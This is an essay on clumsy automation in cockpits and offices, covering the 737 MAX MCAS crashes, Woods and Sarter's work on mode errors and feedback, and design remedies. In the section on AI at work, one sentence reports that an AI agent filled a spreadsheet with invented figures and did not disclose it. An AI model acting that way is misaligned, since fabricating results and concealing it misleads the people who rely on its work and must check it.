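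The Lion Air crew were in difficulty before MCAS activated. In *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, Barshi, Degani and colleagues trace the confusion to the moment of takeoff, when the captain's control column began to shake, warning of a stall. Seconds later the crew got alerts about altitude, airspeed and the feel of the controls. Each pilot in a 737 has a separate set of instruments, and the crew must work out which set is wrong. The captain asked for the checklist for unreliable airspeed, but the first officer had trouble finding it.

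MCAS could act only once the crew had retracted the flaps, as they routinely did after takeoff. The captain used a thumb switch to undo its actions and kept the aircraft flying through 21 activations. He never mentioned this to the first officer, and may not have been fully aware of it. When he handed over the controls, the first officer did not correct enough, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

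Barshi and colleagues also explain why the crew would have found the aircraft hard to understand. If the autopilot wrongly moves the stabiliser to lower the nose, a pilot can stop the movement by pulling back on the column. Boeing disabled this protection while MCAS was active, because MCAS was meant to work when the pilot was pulling back. Pulling back could therefore stop the movement or do nothing, depending on whether the autopilot or MCAS was causing it, and the pilot had no way of telling which it was. Barshi and colleagues class this as a mode error.

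This was a clear case of automation surprise. Woods and Sarter had found such surprises most likely when a machine acts without an immediate instruction, its users have gaps in their knowledge of it, and it gives them little feedback. All three conditions applied to MCAS. It doesn't fit Wiener's idea of clumsy automation well, because crews did not program it or get any relief from it in quiet periods, and with a working sensor it gave them no extra work in busy ones. It had more in common with the safety device on the Nord 262, which also acted on a false signal. A device that crews never have to operate can still create a huge amount of work if it acts on bad data and they have to fight it, as happened with MCAS.

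The warnings come closer to Wiener's pattern. The pilots have nothing to sort out while both sets of instruments agree, but when one set goes wrong, they have to compare the two, find the right checklist and keep flying, all at once. The second set is also most valuable then, because without it they would have nothing to check the faulty readings against.

Telling pilots about MCAS was not enough to prevent the second crash. The Ethiopian crew supposedly knew about the system and how to disable it. They cut the electric power to the stabiliser and tried to move it with a hand wheel, but the air pressed on it too hard at that speed. When they turned the power back on, MCAS started again.

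Accidents like these show how a failure can unfold, but they are weak evidence of when automation usually adds work. Investigators study flights that ended badly, so they nearly always find people who were overloaded at a critical moment. They don't see the flights on which the same device saved a busy crew work.

### Pilot error or too much automation

Whether the automation on the MAX failed depends on what one counts as part of it. The MCAS software did what it was programmed to do with the number it received. If "the automation" means only that software, then it worked, and people looking for a cause turn next to the pilots.

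People in aviation were already arguing this way in the 1990s. In a 1997 paper that Woods and Sarter quote, La Burthe wrote that "clear misuse of automation" had contributed to "crashes of trouble free aircraft", and complained about human factors specialists who spoke against automation as such. Some developers told Woods and Sarter that pilots were erratic, or blamed momentary "brain burps". Others said they had only supplied what the customer asked for.

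Woods and Sarter attributed the accidents to breakdowns in coordination between people and machines, rather than to either human error or over-automation. A mode error, for example, requires both a pilot who has lost track of the mode and a machine that treats the same input differently in different modes. They did not want to blame designers either, writing, "We make no progress if we trade pilot error for designer or manager error." They granted that new cockpit technology had brought both economic and safety benefits, and that some of the developers' excuses reflected real constraints, such as cost, regulation and compatibility with earlier designs.

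Woods and Sarter were particularly interested in what they called "going sour" accidents, in which a minor problem sets off a chain of misjudgements and missed messages, and the crew and the automation together turn a recoverable situation into a dangerous one. Such an accident looks baffling afterwards because reviewers who know the outcome can see every chance the crew had to stop it. Woods and Sarter thought these accidents were rare because pilots usually catch the problem and because several things have to go wrong together.

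Accidents may be rare because the aircraft are well designed, or because pilots often misunderstand the automation but recover without harm, as Woods and Sarter's explanation implies. Accident counts cannot distinguish between these explanations, but observations of ordinary flights could. Woods and Sarter found many such misunderstandings in simulators and occasional ones in airline service. This favours their explanation, though their simulated flights included situations chosen to cause trouble.

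Woods and Sarter's refusal to blame designers is harder to defend after the 737 MAX crashes, because Boeing chose to have MCAS rely on one sensor and to leave it out of the manuals. One can hold Boeing responsible and still accept their practical point that replacing the people who made a bad decision does not remove the pressures that led them to it.

### AI at work

Office workers who use AI face a version of the same problem, since someone has to check what the AI produces. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) hired 48 qualified freelancers and recorded them working on 16 computer tasks, with three people per task. The tasks covered data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design, and included checking attendance records and designing a company's web page. The freelancers could use any tools they liked.

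People used AI in 24.5% of the recorded workflows. In three-quarters of those, they used it for assistance, handing over a particular step such as finding ideas for a logo. In the rest, they relied on it for the whole task. Compared with people who did not use AI, those who used it for assistance were 24.3% faster, and those who delegated whole tasks were 17.7% slower.

Wang and colleagues attribute the slowdown partly to the time people spent checking and correcting the AI's work. They had reason to check, since in separate tests of AI agents working alone, one that could not read scanned bills filled a spreadsheet with plausible figures and did not mention that it had made them up.

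These percentages come from very few people. A quarter of 48 is 12, of whom about nine used AI for assistance and about three delegated whole tasks. They also chose how to use it, and Wang and colleagues suggest that those who delegated everything may have been less skilled at the task to begin with. The tools date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may need less correction. The slowdown deserves further study, but I would not expect the 17.7% figure to hold elsewhere.

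The study better supports the broader claim that automation changes work. Among people who did not use AI, the steps of any two workflows matched 84.0% of the time on average. Workflows matched these unaided ones 76.8% of the time when people used AI for assistance, but only 40.3% of the time when they delegated the whole task. People who delegated reviewed and debugged the work instead of producing it themselves, much as pilots had gone from flying to supervising.

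Average speed, like average workload, doesn't show when the extra work occurs. Suppose someone saves 30 minutes by having AI draft a report in the morning, then spends an extra 20 minutes correcting it just before a five o'clock deadline. She saves 10 minutes overall but is busier just before the deadline. Someone else may lose time overall but do all the extra checking on a quiet afternoon, when it does little harm. Wang and colleagues recorded the order of people's actions but did not compare busy periods with quiet ones.

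The meaning of "clumsy automation" has also shifted. Shukla, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities*, use the term for automation that makes easy tasks easier but does little for demanding ones, or makes them harder. Wiener's definition depends on how busy people are. The two definitions often agree in a cockpit, where the hardest tasks tend to come when the crew is busiest, but they can differ in an office. An AI tool that complicates a difficult design problem during a slow week is clumsy only by the newer definition. If a tool needs fiddly corrections to a simple form while customers are waiting, it is clumsy by Wiener's definition even though the form is easy.

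Shukla and colleagues studied what designers of websites and apps wrote about AI in more than 120 articles and in 62 Reddit posts with 1,575 comments. Most were positive and expected AI to take over repetitive work. One less impressed designer wrote that with "having to verify", the argument that AI saves time "goes out the window". The designer was complaining about the total amount of work and did not mention whether the checking came at a bad time.

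## What the argument asks of designers

Woods argued in the 1996 chapter that designing an automated system means designing a team. The chapter describes four properties that make a machine a poor team member. A machine is strong if it can act on its own, silent if it gives poor feedback about what it is doing, and difficult to direct if giving it new instructions takes a lot of effort. It is clumsy if it interrupts people or adds to their mental work in busy or critical periods. Wiener's use of the word also covered the help such machines give in quiet periods. Customers usually want strong machines, so designers have to work on the other three properties. Woods and his colleagues gave detailed advice on this in the 1994 book and the 1998 report.

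### Before building

Woods and Sarter wanted projects to begin by examining what makes the work difficult, how people use their present tools to cope, and how they cooperate on ordinary and exceptional days. In the 1998 report they complained that in most projects, engineers instead build something they expect to help, attach an interface to it and then test whether people can use it. Testing at that stage may improve details such as button labels, but it is probably too late to ask whether people should be operating the interface at all during an emergency.

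Designers first need to find out when the busy and critical periods come and what people do in them. Workarounds are a good place to look. *Cognitive consequences of clumsy automation on high workload, high consequence human performance* suggests that studying how practitioners tailor a device can reveal how they use information and make decisions, and so guide a better design. For example, Woods and colleagues recorded which menu options physicians chose in their first three months with the heart-surgery monitor, and found that they ignored much of what it offered. A designer could use such a record to decide what to keep on the main screen, but would still have to ask why physicians ignored the rest, since an option that nobody needs for three months may matter in a rare emergency.

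Some busy periods are easy to miss because they are days apart. Lee and Seppelt, in *Human Factors in Automation Design*, report that cargo ships and tankers that once needed 30 to 40 people can now sail with 8 to 12. Automation makes work on the open ocean easier, so owners cut the crew, but the smaller crew has a harder time in port. An observer who spent a week in mid-ocean would see the savings but not the added difficulty later.

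At this stage, the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of its design standard, allows designers to automate a function only if this improves the system's performance without reducing people's involvement, awareness or performance. Read literally, the rule would forbid much automation, since the purpose is often to reduce someone's involvement. It works better as a prompt to ask what people will no longer see or practise.

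### Testing at the worst time

Woods wrote in the chapter that claims about reduced workload often go unexamined. An evaluator testing such a claim has to measure the workload in busy periods separately, because an average can hide an overload, as in the invented workload example.

The 1994 book recommends two steps for finding mode problems. First, the designer diagrams every state the machine can be in and everything that can move it from one state to another. Then practitioners use the machine in scenarios that go beyond textbook cases. Events in these scenarios have to unfold over time, because people may not notice a mode label changing even if it is clear in a still picture. A test of a flight management computer might include a late runway change and a radio call while the pilot is typing. If the escalation principle is right, a test without such complications will miss most of the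 extra work.

This kind of testing is expensive, and nobody can try every combination of complications. Woods and Sarter acknowledged that industry needed sound but economical methods, and asked researchers to help develop them. Workload is also hard to measure quickly and reliably, as an article on the aviation safety site SKYbrary notes. This is a serious obstacle for a machine meant to take over when its operator is overloaded, but it matters less in a simulator, where evaluators can review the recording afterwards and count missed calls and late actions.

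### Fewer modes

The 1992 crash near Strasbourg shows the danger of an extra mode. Woods and colleagues report that the crew apparently entered "33" for a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, but the automation was in a different mode, so it treated the entry as 3,300 feet a minute. At an approach speed of 140 knots, a 3.3-degree descent is only about 800 feet a minute. The crew had less than a minute to notice the error. Similar incidents came to light after the accident, including one at British Airways that ended safely after a ground proximity warning and two at another operator.

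Woods and colleagues thought it a mistake to fix only one pair of modes by making the two numbers look less alike, because other modes could cause the same kind of confusion. They advised designers to remove unneeded modes, make the remaining ones easy to tell apart, and make sure people can reverse a wrong entry before it does harm.

They also considered stricter protections and saw problems with each. A machine that blocks wrong actions needs information about what the user intends, or it will flag almost everything. Requiring every crew member to agree to each mode change keeps everyone informed, but restores some of the work the automation was supposed to remove. Clearing old settings whenever someone enters a new target would prevent surprises from forgotten instructions, but add steps. In a busy period, the last two could easily become clumsy automation themselves.

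Removing modes is harder than it sounds, because manufacturers add them to sell one device to several kinds of customer. Woods and Sarter found that airlines used different modes and disagreed about which were "basic", and that modes with the same purpose had different names on different flight decks. If a manufacturer removes a mode, some airline may have relied on it. Simplification therefore requires competitors in several countries to agree.

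### Feedback that people can read at a glance

During the Apollo 13 mission in 1970, an oxygen tank exploded on the way to the Moon. The pressure in the tank was 996 pounds per square inch, rose to 1,008 a second later, and had fallen to 19 three seconds after that. These figures were on the controllers' screens, but none of the three people who might have noticed them did, because the figures were among dozens of other numbers. On a graph, the same four seconds appear as a small rise followed by a steep drop. Woods and colleagues use the case to show how a display can contain the crucial data and still hide the event.

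The chapter uses the word "observability" rather than "feedback" because the important thing is how much mental work people must do to get meaning from the data, and adding data can increase that work. Woods and Sarter set three requirements for cockpit displays, which should highlight changes, show what the automation will do next and when, and let a pilot spot something abnormal without reading each item. They proposed testing whether a display helps people notice things they were not looking for.

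Their model was the moving map, which shows an aircraft's position and planned route in one picture. They wanted a similar display for climbs and descents but expected it to be much harder to design. Lee and Seppelt, however, describe how such a display misled the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty. The ship lost its satellite navigation signal, and its equipment began estimating the position from speed and heading. For more than 24 hours, the electronic chart showed the ship on course while it drifted miles away, until the ship ran aground. A display that is easy to read at a glance also has to show how good its data are, because otherwise it will make wrong information more convincing.

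### Automation that hides the trouble

Woods and Sarter discuss one feedback problem at length. Ice on a wing, or trouble with an engine, can make an aircraft tend to roll to one side. The autopilot moves the controls the other way to counteract this. As the trouble grows, it corrects more and the aircraft stays level, so the crew may see nothing wrong. Eventually the autopilot nears the limit of what it can correct. The crew then have to take over an aircraft that is already hard to control, without knowing why, and may do so too late. Woods and Sarter call this a bumpy transfer of control. A human pilot at the controls would probably have mentioned much earlier that keeping the aircraft level was taking unusual effort.

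The obvious remedy is an alarm that sounds when the correction passes a threshold. Woods and Sarter objected that such thresholds are often too early or too late. Some invented figures show why. Express the correction as a percentage of the most the autopilot can apply, so that

warning time = (100 − alarm threshold) ÷ growth in correction per minute.

| Alarm threshold | Warning if the correction grows by 2 points a minute | Warning if it grows by 40 points a minute |
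|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 minutes | 30 seconds |
| 40% | 30 minutes | 90 seconds |

With the alarm threshold at 80%, the crew have plenty of time if ice builds slowly and very little if it builds fast. Lowering it to 40% gives them another minute in the fast case. But if ordinary turbulence often pushes the correction to 50% for a moment, the alarm will also sound on many flights when nothing is wrong, and crews will learn to ignore it.

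A continuous signal has a different fault. A tone that sounded whenever the autopilot adjusted the controls would sound all the time in normal flight. It would indicate that the autopilot was working, which the crew already assume, and not that it was struggling. It would also distract them from more serious problems.

Woods and Sarter wanted feedback that increases in stages to show when the automation is having difficulty, when it is taking extreme action, and when two parts of the system are competing for the same control surface. The system would need to track the size of the automation's correction, how fast it is growing, and how long it has lasted. One possible design would always show the correction as a small mark on the main display, highlight the mark if the correction kept growing, and add a sound only when little time was left. Designers would still have to decide what counts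 as extreme in different conditions and how to rank the warning against others, since several can arrive within seconds, as they did on the 737 MAX. Woods and Sarter offered no finished design and expected people to work out the details by building prototypes and watching crews use them.

### Changing part of what the machine does

Better feedback is of limited use if the crew can respond only by switching the automation off. Woods and Sarter criticised designs that offer only a choice between fully automatic and fully manual control. Operators who leave the automation running can't use what they know about the situation to guide it, and those who take over lose the computer's help with the whole task, usually when things are already going wrong.

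Designers can instead let people change part of the solution and leave the rest to the machine. Lee and Seppelt mention a flight-planning system that could lead pilots into very poor decisions because it treated weather forecasts as fact. A pilot who distrusted the forecast for one area could tell a more directable system to avoid that area and recalculate the rest of the route, rather than plan everything by hand or accept a route he thought dangerous. The panel to which 737-300 pilots "escaped" from their keyboards partly worked this way, since the autopilot kept flying the plane.

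Woods and Sarter warned that it is hard to design for users who sometimes want to control one part of a problem in detail and at other times want to make only a broad correction. A system that allowed for every case could have as many options as the systems Woods and Sarter wanted to simplify.

### Whether the remedies work

Some experimental evidence supports better displays. In *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, Wickens (2021) described work by Fitri Trapsilyawati in Singapore with 48 people who had air traffic control experience. A computer advised them on how to keep aircraft apart. After several rounds of correct advice, it recommended a manoeuvre that would have put an aircraft in conflict with another. Half the participants had a display that showed the traffic from the side, so they could see differences in altitude that are hard to judge on an ordinary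 radar screen. The display helped slightly when the advice was good, and greatly reduced the harm when the advice first failed. Participants who had it also answered questions about the traffic more accurately.

Researchers call this transparency, but the display showed the traffic, not the computer's reasoning. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people catch bad advice more easily when they can see the situation it concerns, but weaker evidence that they benefit from seeing what a machine is doing, which was Woods and Sarter's main concern. The central comparison also rests on few observations, because each person could experience a first failure only once. Wickens himself said the full experiment remained to be done, because the researchers had not tested how people coped when a less automated aid failed.

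He also described a simulation of a robotic arm used in space. Participants steered the arm themselves, steered it along a guidance line, or watched an autopilot follow the line. The autopilot did best on the normal trials. On the seventh trial, the system had the wrong coordinates and the line led into a table, and the people watching the autopilot did worst. Steering along the line gave some of the autopilot's benefit with little of its harm. This favours tools that leave part of the task with people, at least for a hard steering task.

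Neither experiment tested graded warnings or the removal of modes, and Wickens did not report separate results for busy and quiet periods. An extra display might help in quiet periods but get in the way during busy ones. Jamieson and Skraaning argue that researchers should move from artificial tasks towards the problems that designers of real workplaces face. That would mean testing these remedies with professional crews at peak load.

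### Costs, and why designers seldom take the advice

Even good feedback takes attention. Woods and colleagues note that someone who already has too much to look at may miss another visual signal, while a sound may interrupt something more important. Vibration can avoid both problems, as in the control column that shakes to warn of a stall, but a cockpit has room for only a few such signals. Woods and Sarter therefore opposed adding an indicator after each incident. Each addition may be reasonable, but together they can make the cockpit harder to read.

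Training is the usual alternative to redesign, but airlines were cutting it. Some taught only the basic modes and left pilots to learn the rest in service, so the hardest material got the least instruction. When training methods improved, airlines tended to shorten training rather than raise the standard. Lee and Seppelt report a related problem in shipping, where 75% of the items on a US Coast Guard radar exam tested skills that the new equipment had automated. Spending money on training therefore doesn't guarantee that people are prepared for the work that automation leaves them.

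Woods and his colleagues gave several reasons why designers rarely acted on this. Practitioners hide the problem by coping with it, and when they fail to cope, reviewers tend to focus on the person. Cook, Woods and a colleague examined six months of incidents in one medical service and found that official reviews of incidents involving clumsy computer systems rarely considered how people interacted with those systems. Designers also work under pressure and often settle a question by doing whatever their software tools make easy.

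The 1998 report adds an economic explanation. A safer cockpit benefits the whole industry, but the company that changes its design pays for the change and risks legal and commercial harm if it goes wrong. Regulators have already approved the old design. Accidents are rare, so each party can argue that the present system is safe enough or that someone else should act. Trainers ask for simpler equipment, while designers ask for better training and for air traffic control to accommodate their automation.

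This plausibly explains why companies would neglect even good advice, but it doesn't show that all of the advice is worth its cost. Woods and colleagues were aware of this, and they open *Behind Human Error* with a parable in which "enlightened people" tell an organisation that its accident was not simply the operator's fault. When the managers ask how they can know that the proposed fixes will be "worth the fortunes required", the enlightened people hesitate to answer.
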